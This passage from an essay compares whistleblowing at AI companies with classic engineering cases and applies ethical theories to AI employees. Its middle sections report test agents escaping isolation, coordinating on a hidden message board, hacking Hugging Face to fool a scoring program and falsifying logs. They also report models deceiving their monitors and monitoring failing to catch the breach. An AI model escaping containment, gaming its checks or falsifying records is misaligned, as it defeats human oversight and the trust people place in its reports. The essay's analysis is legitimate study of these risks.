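| **Employer's reasons** | Nothing in writing, an alleged accusation of disloyalty | Alleged mishandling of information, with no written details according to the researchers |
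| **What weakened the employees' position** | They falsely denied helping Helix | Some of them had set messages to disappear |
| **Result** | Settlement in 1975, reportedly for $75,000 | No known lawsuit or settlement by late November 2026 |

In both cases, the employer looked for a source after information reached the press, and found employees who had been talking to someone outside management. Neither employer gave its critics a detailed written explanation, so outsiders could not judge whether the punishment was fair.

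The biggest difference from the BART case is that the two sides at OpenAI disagree about what the researchers did. The BART engineers had given Helix their material, so the argument there was mainly about whether this justified firing them. OpenAI had a serious reason to act if the researchers gave its secrets to an outsider without permission, but not if they only did the work it had assigned them.

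This also affects whether they count as whistleblowers. The researchers say they raised concerns internally, which is internal dissent, and spoke to evaluators with permission, which is ordinary work. OpenAI accuses them of going outside its rules, but an employee can break a confidentiality policy without disclosing any danger. Casar called them whistleblowers, but neither side has established the facts needed to support that. Their public letter after the dismissals is closer to external disclosure, though it mostly contained recommendations.

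OpenAI also had more to protect than BART, whose engineers had gone to Helix, one of its own directors. The design of a new AI model is valuable to rivals and foreign governments, so even a company that welcomed criticism would investigate a leak. But OpenAI had put Korbak in regular contact with METR, while BART never told its engineers to talk to Helix. A company that assigns an employee to talk to an outside group needs to say in advance which channels they may use.

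Another difference is that BART's managers rejected their engineers' criticism, while OpenAI says it agrees with what the researchers recommended. If so, the company had less reason to silence them. But a company can support a goal in public and still resent employees who press it to move faster.

Later reviews showed that the BART engineers were right about supervision, but that did not settle whether BART was entitled to fire them. Similarly, proof that Astra's reasoning is hard to monitor would not show why OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang. To find that out, someone would need to see the company's investigation records, including what information it thought they had mishandled and how it treated other employees who did the same.

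### What the companies changed

Some warnings led to changes without a ruling on who was right. After the news site Vox reported on OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, the company said it was removing some of the harshest terms. It also set up an anonymous hotline, and that October it became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that the policy contained few specific guarantees. The policy also sent complaints through the legal team, which would have to defend the company against them.

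Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate that the company's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. AIWI says Microsoft updated some safety features but kept the product on the market.

OpenAI also gave security more attention after years of internal complaints. In August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to a person familiar with the matter. The Hugging Face attack had happened a month earlier, so it may have mattered more than the complaints.

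The companies have also let outsiders see more. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures. Anthropic's employees now have a rule about what they may discuss, which is at least part of what the three OpenAI researchers had asked for.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable.

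Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing rumours, but an employee's warning may go no further than Apollo if OpenAI will not confirm it and no other evidence exists. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Wang worries that employees will now be too afraid to tell the evaluators what is happening.

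## How does warning about AI differ from these engineering cases?

The dismissals at OpenAI look much like those at BART, but AI staff are often warning about something less familiar than train controls. Thiokol's engineers feared that a rocket's joints would fail in a launch on a cold morning, whereas some AI employees fear that systems nobody has built yet could kill everyone. The engineering cases are a good comparison for an AI employee who reports something that has already happened, but a much weaker one for an employee who predicts a catastrophe, although the engineers were making predictions too.

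### Scorched seals and forecasts

Roger Boisjoly could show photographs of soot that had got past an O-ring, but an AI employee who warns that a future system will escape human control has no such photographs to show. This warning assumes that companies will build far more capable systems, that those systems will act against their developers' intentions, and that people will not stop them in time. Each assumption is open to dispute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) notes that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are and that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation.

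But the engineers hadn't seen the disaster they feared either. Every earlier shuttle had come back, and none had launched in such cold. William LeMessurier had only a calculation and no damage to show, and the repair it prompted may have been unnecessary. Thiokol's prediction was still much firmer than a forecast about AI, because engineers could chill a piece of rubber and measure how slowly it sprang back. Nobody can run a comparable test on a model that doesn't exist yet. The difference is one of degree, and it narrowed in the summer of 2026, when AI employees gained evidence closer to the scorched seals from earlier shuttle flights.

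### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The models ran as agents, carrying out long series of actions without a person approving each one. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this.

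OpenAI had missed several signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board about a month before a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the server that held the board. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing, but the managers in charge had not understood that the board existed or why it mattered. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

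Something similar happened before the Challenger launch, when Marshall's officials knew about Thiokol's objections and the launch director did not. But the Marshall officials chose not to pass them on, whereas OpenAI describes a failure to connect what different teams knew.

OpenAI asked two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist to investigate. After six days on OpenAI's premises, they reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but wrongly believed the test's scoring program would catch them. Their written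 reasoning suggests they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scoring program.

The investigators took no payment, but their investigation covered only seven agreed questions, which left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, though the investigators say they marked every removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model, and the records were so long that they relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. Some of the attacking agents had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would also require running every model involved and searching the training data.

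The incident is closer to the soot behind an O-ring than to the loss of Challenger, because a barrier failed but the damage was limited. It is strong evidence that agents can escape from a test and knowingly act outside their instructions, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone, which would take far greater abilities and probably different aims. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their own models had hacked real systems during testing, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

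AI may differ from the O-rings in kind, not just degree, because engineers could see the soot on a scorched seal, but AI agents can falsify their records. About 7% of the agents whose records the investigators studied had done so. The cases they found were small experiments, aimed at fooling the scoring program rather than people. A researcher quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* expects that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully." If so, evidence of danger could become scarcer as the danger grows, and a company that waits for proof may never get it. Sceptics can fairly reply that nobody can test a fear if missing evidence counts as a bad sign.

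### No agreed line between safe and unsafe

An engineer checking the Citicorp tower could compare the number of bolts in a joint with the number the standard required. There is no comparable standard for deciding when an AI model is too dangerous to train or release, so two researchers can agree about every test result and still disagree about what the company should do.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a partial solution. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and a model with a perplexity of four is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until their ability to understand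 and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone.

Perplexity measures a model's ability rather than its danger, and it misses some of that ability. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks different companies' scores are not directly comparable, and that Pachocki named no first limit or date. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who was unsure perplexity was the right measure for slowing development, but thought it much better than counting computing power.

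Engineers use rough limits too. Thiokol's limit of 53°F was the coldest temperature at which the shuttle had flown, and nobody knew whether the seals would fail at 52. A limit on perplexity could similarly mark where experience with an AI ends, and it would give employees a definite rule to point to, provided that their company could not change it.

Without an agreed limit, the burden of proof matters a lot. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic has been circulating. Under the bill, to stop a company from training a model, the government would have to convince a court that the risk was imminent, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The court's order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin thinks it is unclear whether even a credible 10% chance of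 human extinction in the next year would be enough to get one.

A government order to stop work is more drastic than a contractor's advice to wait for warmer weather, so it is reasonable to require more evidence for it. But requiring officials to say how and when a model will fail would put them in the same position as Thiokol's engineers, who lost the argument because they could not prove the joint would fail.

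### What is there to repair?

LeMessurier could tell the welders which joint to fix next, but someone who tells an AI company to slow down is asking for time without saying what to do with it. Platformer complained in 2024 that insiders' open letters contained little about what safe development would look like.

Thiokol's engineers had no repair to offer on the evening before the launch either. They asked NASA to wait for warmer weather, and the joint was redesigned after the accident. Waiting was still a good remedy for that launch because the temperature was sure to rise. A pause in AI development helps only if people learn something during it, and nobody knows how long that would take.

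AI employees have begun to ask for more specific things. Their July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). Mikita Balesni asked companies to avoid particular designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read, which a company can agree or refuse to do. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Executives have made proposals too. In June 2026, Amodei published an essay alongside Anthropic's proposal for a law on testing frontier models.

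OpenAI also announced repairs after the Hugging Face attack, including better isolation of tests, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of the agents' reasoning. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers say better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The training may be partly at fault. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting answers by unintended methods, which can teach them to use such methods again.

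Some insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI think the safety problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Those who want training to stop are the furthest from LeMessurier's position, because they have no specific repair to propose, as he did when he identified the joints to weld.

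### One launch, many releases

NASA had to decide on a particular morning whether to launch Challenger, and the launch director could have said no. AI companies train, test and release models continually. They also have competitors that may go ahead if they wait, whereas NASA had no rival ready to launch in its place. An AI company can therefore argue that heeding a warning would give the lead to a less careful competitor and make nobody safer.

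That argument works better against a general slowdown than against fixing a particular fault. If OpenAI had stopped its test on 27 June and found out what the agents were doing, it would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, whatever its rivals did. The decision whether to stop the test also had a definite time and people in charge of it, much like a launch. Some of the engineering cases, meanwhile, had no deadline. Ford could have changed the Pinto's fuel tank at almost any point while it was selling the car.

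The decision to release a model may not be the most important one. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. An employee who waits for a release date to raise a concern could be too late.

A general slowdown would need rivals to cooperate. When Dario Amodei called for one in a September essay, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all agreed, which WLRN calls a rare meeting of minds. But agreeing in public is easy. Days earlier, Fortune had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training but were also said to be working on more powerful models. A law could bind all of them. The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". But House Speaker Mike Johnson said the day after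 Amodei's essay that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

### When the chief executive already agrees

Before the Challenger accident, NASA's leaders did not tell the public that the booster joints might fail, whereas the leaders of AI companies talk openly about their fears. Altman said in September that "we are just sailing in unknown waters," according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its share offering. If a chief executive already says that AI could be catastrophic, an employee who says the same seems to have nothing to reveal.

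But a general warning can leave out the details people need to act. A car company that admits cars sometimes catch fire has not disclosed its crash tests. In June 2026 anyone could read that OpenAI's leaders worried about powerful AI, but outsiders did not know that its agents were already evading their restrictions. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on interviews with more than two dozen sources about models the public could not examine. According to Daily Sabah, the sources described advanced internal models that gave deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them.

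Executives may also be more worried than they admit. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Outsiders cannot easily check a claim about private conversations, and executives' fears do not show that a catastrophe is coming. Still, people deciding how far to trust a company's public statements would want to know about those fears.

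AI leaders' openness about danger can make employees' warnings less believable. According to Fortune (2026), sceptics suspect AI companies of talking about danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon felt he had to deny that his warning was a "marketing stunt". When President Trump dismissed the leaders' calls for a slowdown, he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Promotion is a plausible motive for a company about to sell shares, but less so for someone who has just resigned from it.

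### When colleagues disagree

According to Boisjoly, none of Thiokol's engineers spoke in favour of launching, whereas an AI employee who predicts a catastrophe can easily find equally qualified people who think it very unlikely. Some of those who dismiss the fears have an obvious interest in continued development, such as Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use. He calls the fears a distraction, though he also says "we have to shut the labs down" if the models prove unsafe. Counting how many employees are worried doesn't settle the matter either, because people who already fear AI may be more likely to take jobs in AI safety.

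The engineers had less support from other experts than the usual stories suggest. Technically trained managers at Marshall disputed Thiokol's reasoning. Only a few engineers saw LeMessurier's calculation before the welding began, and wider scrutiny decades later contradicted his analysis of the wind.

Disagreement about a risk is a poor reason to ignore it. Suppose half the experts put the chance of a disaster at 10% and the other half at 0.1%. Someone with no reason to trust either half more should act as though the chance were about 5%, which is half the higher estimate but about fifty times the lower one. But an employee who warns of the risk should mention the disagreement, because listeners who discover it later will trust the employee less.

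People disagree far less about what has already happened. OpenAI and the outside investigators wrote separate accounts of the Hugging Face attack that agree on the main events.

### Three kinds of AI warning

How much these differences matter depends on whether the employee is reporting a documented incident, a breach of the company's own safety policy, or a forecast of catastrophe.

| | Documented incident | Breach of safety policy | Forecast of catastrophe |
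|---|---|---|---|
| **AI example** | Agents evade restrictions during a test | A company skips a test it promised to run | AI could kill everyone within a decade |
| **What an outsider can check** | Logs, alerts and witnesses | The policy and the test records | The reasoning, but not yet the outcome |
| **Closest engineering parallel** | Soot behind the O-rings, failed Pinto crash tests | Too few bolts in the Citicorp joints | LeMessurier's calculation about storms |

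The Challenger and Pinto warnings mostly resemble reports of a documented incident. The engineers were predicting harm, but they based their predictions on something that had gone wrong in a flight or a test. The BART engineers' complaints about supervision are closer to reports of a policy breach, although the engineers were applying their own professional standards rather than a policy BART had published.

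A breach of policy is often the easiest of the three to establish, because an outsider can compare what the company promised with what it did. But this comparison doesn't show how dangerous the breach was. A company can break a pointless rule without hurting anyone, and a disaster can happen even when an organization follows its rules. NASA, for example, repeatedly used a formal procedure to waive its own launch constraint.

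Only LeMessurier's warning was close to a pure forecast, because he acted before anything had visibly gone wrong. But his forecast had advantages that forecasts about AI lack: he was predicting what wind would do to one existing building, he had weather records to work from, and the repair was cheap.

A warning about a weakness can later be backed by a documented incident. Two OpenAI employees reportedly told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly, and its monitoring later failed to catch the Hugging Face attack in time.

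### When is a one-in-twenty warning worth heeding?

Suppose one in twenty warnings about AI is true, and acting on any warning means a delay that costs $100 million. Acting on twenty warnings then costs $2 billion and prevents one disaster. If the disaster would have done $10 billion of damage, the company should act on all twenty, even though nineteen are false alarms.

More generally, heeding a warning pays if the chance that it is true, multiplied by the chance that a delay would prevent the harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds the cost of the delay. Changing any of those numbers can reverse the answer:

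| Chance the warning is true | Chance a delay prevents the harm | Size of the harm | Expected benefit of heeding it | Worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 100% | $10 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| 1 in 20 | 10% | $10 billion | $50 million | No |
| 1 in 200 | 100% | $10 billion | $50 million | No |
| 1 in 200 | 10% | $10 trillion | $5 billion | Yes |

If the possible harm is large enough, almost any warning passes a cost-benefit test. If a catastrophe would kill a billion people and each life is valued at $10 million, a delay certain to prevent it would be worth $100 million even if only one such warning in 100 million were true. A company that followed this test would have to stop for nearly every frightening story. Whether to delay depends on whether the real chance of catastrophe is one in twenty or one in a billion. Nobody can measure that chance, because there is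 no record of past AI catastrophes to count. Nobody can measure the chance that a delay would help either, especially if rivals carry on.

False alarms also make people less willing to listen. Suppose managers are certain to heed the first warning, but each false alarm makes them 10% less likely to heed the next. After nineteen false alarms, the chance that they heed the twentieth warning is about 14%. If the true warning is equally likely to be any of the twenty, managers have a 44% chance of heeding it.

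Employees might respond by withholding the weaker warnings. If they could drop ten of the false alarms and keep the true warning, its chance of being heeded would rise to 65%. But if they dropped ten warnings at random, they would drop the true one half the time, and the overall chance that managers hear and heed it would fall to about 33%. So withholding warnings helps only if employees can tell which ones are weak. The 10% figure is invented, and the real loss of trust could be much smaller or larger. Managers can also lose trust in an employee who was right, because a warning that leads to a successful repair may later look like a false alarm.

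The calculation is easier when a warning costs little to check, as is often true of a documented incident. Suppose stopping OpenAI's test on 27 June would have cost $1 million. If there was a one-in-twenty chance that the alert pointed to a serious problem, stopping would have been worthwhile as long as that problem would otherwise have caused more than $20 million of harm. The attack that followed led OpenAI to pause some of its work and delay its next model, which probably cost the company far more than $20 million.

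## What would the theories ask of an AI employee?

Even when a company ought to heed a warning, an employee has to decide whether to give it, and to whom. Richard De George's theory focuses mainly on the harm a disclosure could prevent, and Michael Davis's on the employee's complicity. Under both, an engineer should usually report a break-in that her AI company is hiding. The theories give different answers for an evaluator whose company skipped a promised safety test. Neither clearly requires a researcher who fears a future catastrophe to speak up.

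### Three employees

In a hypothetical case, an engineer finds logs showing that her company's AI agents broke into a hospital supplier's network during a test and copied its passwords. Five weeks later, the company has told neither the supplier nor any regulator. Her manager and the head of security have told her to leave it to the lawyers.

At another company, an evaluator tests models before release. In its published policy, the company promises to run four tests on each new model, including one that checks for help with biological weapons. To meet a launch date, the company skipped that test, then announced that it had followed its policy. The evaluator's manager says the previous model passed that test easily.

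A researcher at a third company knows of no broken rules or hidden incidents. She estimates a one in ten chance that the company's programme will end in a catastrophe, because she has seen how poorly her colleagues understand their models. Her managers have heard her out and think she is too pessimistic.

All three chose their jobs and learned what they know at work, so they meet Davis's first two conditions. The table applies the others.

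| Condition | Engineer | Evaluator | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **De George:** serious harm | Yes, while the passwords work | Unknown without the test | Yes, if a 10% chance is enough |
| **De George:** told superiors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **De George:** tried every internal channel | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| **De George:** convincing evidence | Yes | Of a broken promise, not of danger | No |
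| **De George:** disclosure will prevent the harm | Yes, if the supplier finds out | Uncertain | No |
| **Davis:** serious wrongdoing | Yes | Yes, if the false announcement is serious enough | Only if building the system is itself a serious wrong |
| **Davis:** own work contributes | Depends on her job | Yes | Depends on her job |
| **Davis:** beliefs justified and true | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

### The hidden break-in

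Once the engineer has tried the company's directors, De George's theory would both permit and require her to disclose the break-in. The main difficulty is how long she must wait. California law requires a large developer to pass internal reports to its directors only once a quarter, which is too slow while someone could still use the passwords. She could write to a director herself and allow a few days for an answer.

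The engineer has strong evidence that disclosure will work, because the supplier can change its passwords as soon as it learns of the problem. She has reason to tell the supplier or a regulator rather than a newspaper, since a news story could alert criminals before the supplier has fixed anything. AI agents can falsify their logs, so she should look for a second record, such as network traffic.

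Under Davis's theory, she would have a duty to speak if her work helps the company hide the break-in, for example because she writes its security assurances to customers. She would have no such duty if she worked on billing and came across the logs.

Suppose the supplier has changed its passwords for some other reason, and the AI company has deleted its copies and fixed the test. Little harm is left to prevent, so De George's conditions may no longer even permit disclosure. On Davis's theory, the duty to disclose remains because the company is still deceiving the supplier. Davis's answer is better here, because the supplier needs to know about the break-in to check what else the agents touched.

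### The skipped test

The evaluator cannot show that the model will do serious harm, because he doesn't have the results of the skipped test. Read strictly, De George's conditions would therefore neither permit nor require him to go public. But The Ethics Centre's version of the harm condition covers what a firm does through its "product or policy", and a habit of skipping tests can be dangerous even if skipping one probably isn't. Suppose the test would find a dangerous model once in every fifty releases. Skipping it once then carries a 2% chance of releasing such a model, and skipping it for ten releases raises the chance of releasing at least one to about 18%.

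On that reading, he may go public after raising the problem with the directors, but he has no duty to, because he can prove only that a promise was broken. If he only had to show that a competent outsider should investigate, he would have a duty to tell a regulator.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) discusses a similar situation, in which an engineer finds a severe flaw in a model and a research lead who wants to release it anyway threatens to fire them for speaking up. The paper proposes an ethics board that the engineer could contact and that could take the matter to the directors. The evaluator has a weaker case because he has found no flaw, but he is also asking for less. A board independent of management could settle his complaint by getting the company to run the test.

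For Davis, the false announcement matters more than the model. If the company had openly dropped the test, it might have been reckless, but it would not have deceived anyone. Instead it claimed to have followed its policy, and the evaluator's three genuine results make that claim believable. The evaluator's work therefore contributes to the deception, much as Roger Boisjoly's help with his superiors' testimony would have. Lying about a biological weapons test is surely a serious wrong, so Davis's theory requires the evaluator to reveal the lie, even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

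Transformer points out that the public and regulators can probably learn only from insiders whether companies really carry out their voluntary tests. Beri and Baker argue for official whistleblower programmes because they think these could uncover breaches of many other AI rules and so make those rules more effective.

### The one-in-ten forecast

The researcher mostly has an argument to disclose. Saunders's *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* separates concerns about risk from trade secrets and other confidential information. The researcher can explain why she is worried without revealing how the company trains its models. De George's theory would probably permit that once she has raised her concerns with the directors, and loyalty to her employer is a weak reason to forbid it even before then.

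De George's theory would not require her to speak, because her case meets neither of the conditions for a duty. Experts disagree about her estimate, and even an impartial observer who accepted it might think the company is right to continue, on the grounds that a more reckless rival would otherwise develop the technology first. She also has no strong evidence that another warning would help, since more than a thousand AI employees have already signed a call for slower development.

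Davis's theory applies only if building the system is a serious wrong, and the researcher's estimate alone does not settle that. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. Yet he took a job there, and he believes the company probably does more good than harm, given that others will build the technology anyway. So someone can share the researcher's estimate and still deny that the company is doing the kind of wrong that Davis's theory requires.

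Suppose the researcher believes it is a serious wrong, and that her work on training larger models contributes to it. Davis's conditions then require her to reveal what she knows, but doing so would not end her complicity. The engineer ends the concealment by telling the supplier about the break-in, and can then go back to work. But if the researcher publishes her fears and keeps training larger models, she contributes as much as before. Her belief therefore gives her a stronger reason to stop the work than to talk about it.

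*Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) argues that people who staff military AI systems are personally responsible for complicity in what it calls genocide, and that professional duty can conflict with their own morality. The paper concerns deaths that have already happened, whereas the researcher would be complicit in imposing a risk. Most people's sense of complicity is much less clear when a risk may never cause harm.

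### Objecting, refusing, leaving and telling

An internal objection protects the public if it reaches somebody who can stop the work. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) urges AI companies to state publicly who has that power, not just the power to recommend a delay, and compares it with the poll before a rocket launch: "One no is enough." Thiokol's executives had such a veto over the Challenger launch and gave it up, so the person who holds the veto must also be willing to use it. Objecting does little to reduce an employee's own complicity if she then carries on with the work.

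Refusing a task ends the employee's contribution to it. The evaluator could refuse to put his name to the safety report, and its absence might lead someone to ask why. But if the engineer refused to run any more tests, her company would still have the supplier's passwords. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a course that prepares students to choose whether to refuse. A student who objects may be told that it is simply their job, and one who persists may face dismissal. The course treats giving in as understandable, especially for someone with a mortgage or a family. Under Davis's theory, giving in is harder to excuse if the task is part of a serious wrong.

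Resignation stops an employee's future contributions but not the effects of past work, and it removes someone who might have noticed the next problem. If the engineer or the evaluator left quietly, they might feel better, but the supplier and the public would know no more than before. Resignation suits the researcher better, because her objection is to the work itself. Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo both left and gave public warnings, which gave outsiders a reason to ask about their former employers.

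People have the same argument about companies that do business in places with immoral practices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some companies withdraw to avoid complicity and to put pressure on a society or an industry, while critics doubt that withdrawal works and prefer to push for change from within. An employee who leaves exerts less pressure than a large company that withdraws, unless many employees leave together or the one who leaves is hard to replace.

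If the directors do nothing, the best course for the engineer and the evaluator is to report to a regulator. The regulator can check logs and test records without publishing them, and probably counts as the "suitable representative of the public" that Davis's theory allows. A regulator is less useful to the researcher, because she has no breach to report.

Going to the press could reach everyone at risk, including people the regulator has failed to protect, but nobody can withdraw a story that turns out to be wrong. For the evaluator, going to the press makes most sense if both the directors and the regulator ignore him, since the public has been relying on the company's false announcement. It could also end his part in the deception, even if the company never runs the test.

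### Would someone less careful take the job?

People who worry about AI but work for a company that develops it often say that if they left, someone less careful would replace them. They could mean that their harmful work makes no difference because someone else would do it, or that they make the work safer than a replacement would.

80,000 Hours' careers guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated 2024) rejects the claim that doing harmful work makes no difference because someone else would do it anyway. A company usually hires the candidate it expects to do the job best, so its second choice would probably do the harmful work less well. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that developers are short of talented people, in which case an extra hire means more work gets done. The guide adds that common sense weighs strongly against doing harm oneself,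 even if someone else would do it otherwise. Davis's theory supports this. An accountant who falsifies a company's books is still guilty even if the next applicant would have falsified them too.

An employee's claim to make the work safer is more plausible, but it depends on the job. 80,000 Hours thinks some safety or security roles can reduce the risk even at a company that is increasing it overall, whereas most roles mainly speed up development. Carlsmith also argues that a good person can rightly work for a harmful institution. He accepts that an employee will normally strengthen whatever the institution is doing, but thinks some work does enough good to outweigh this. One reader replied that Carlsmith had written a full justification for not joining Anthropic and then joined, and that he could have campaigned for an international treaty instead. The reader has a point, because the comparison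 should include the useful work a careful person could do elsewhere, as well as what a careless employee would do in the same job.

A careful employee may also become less careful. Dennis Gioia joined Ford believing that he could change business from the inside, then voted twice against recalling the Pinto. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has a 10% chance each year of developing a serious fault, and that a careful engineer would notice half of such faults while her replacement would notice a fifth. If both report everything they notice, the yearly chance of an unreported fault is 5% with her and 8% with the replacement. If she learns to keep quiet about half of what she notices, the chance with her rises to 7.5%, barely better than with the replacement.

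Carlsmith took some precautions against this. He published his views before he joined, arranged to write about most subjects without the company's approval, and planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave. An employee could go further by writing down in advance what would make her object, report or resign, and giving the list to a friend outside the company.

The replacement argument is weakest as a reason for silence, because the engineer's willingness to report break-ins was the reason to prefer her to a less careful replacement. She might reason that if she reports the current break-in, she will lose her job and her replacement will hide the next one.
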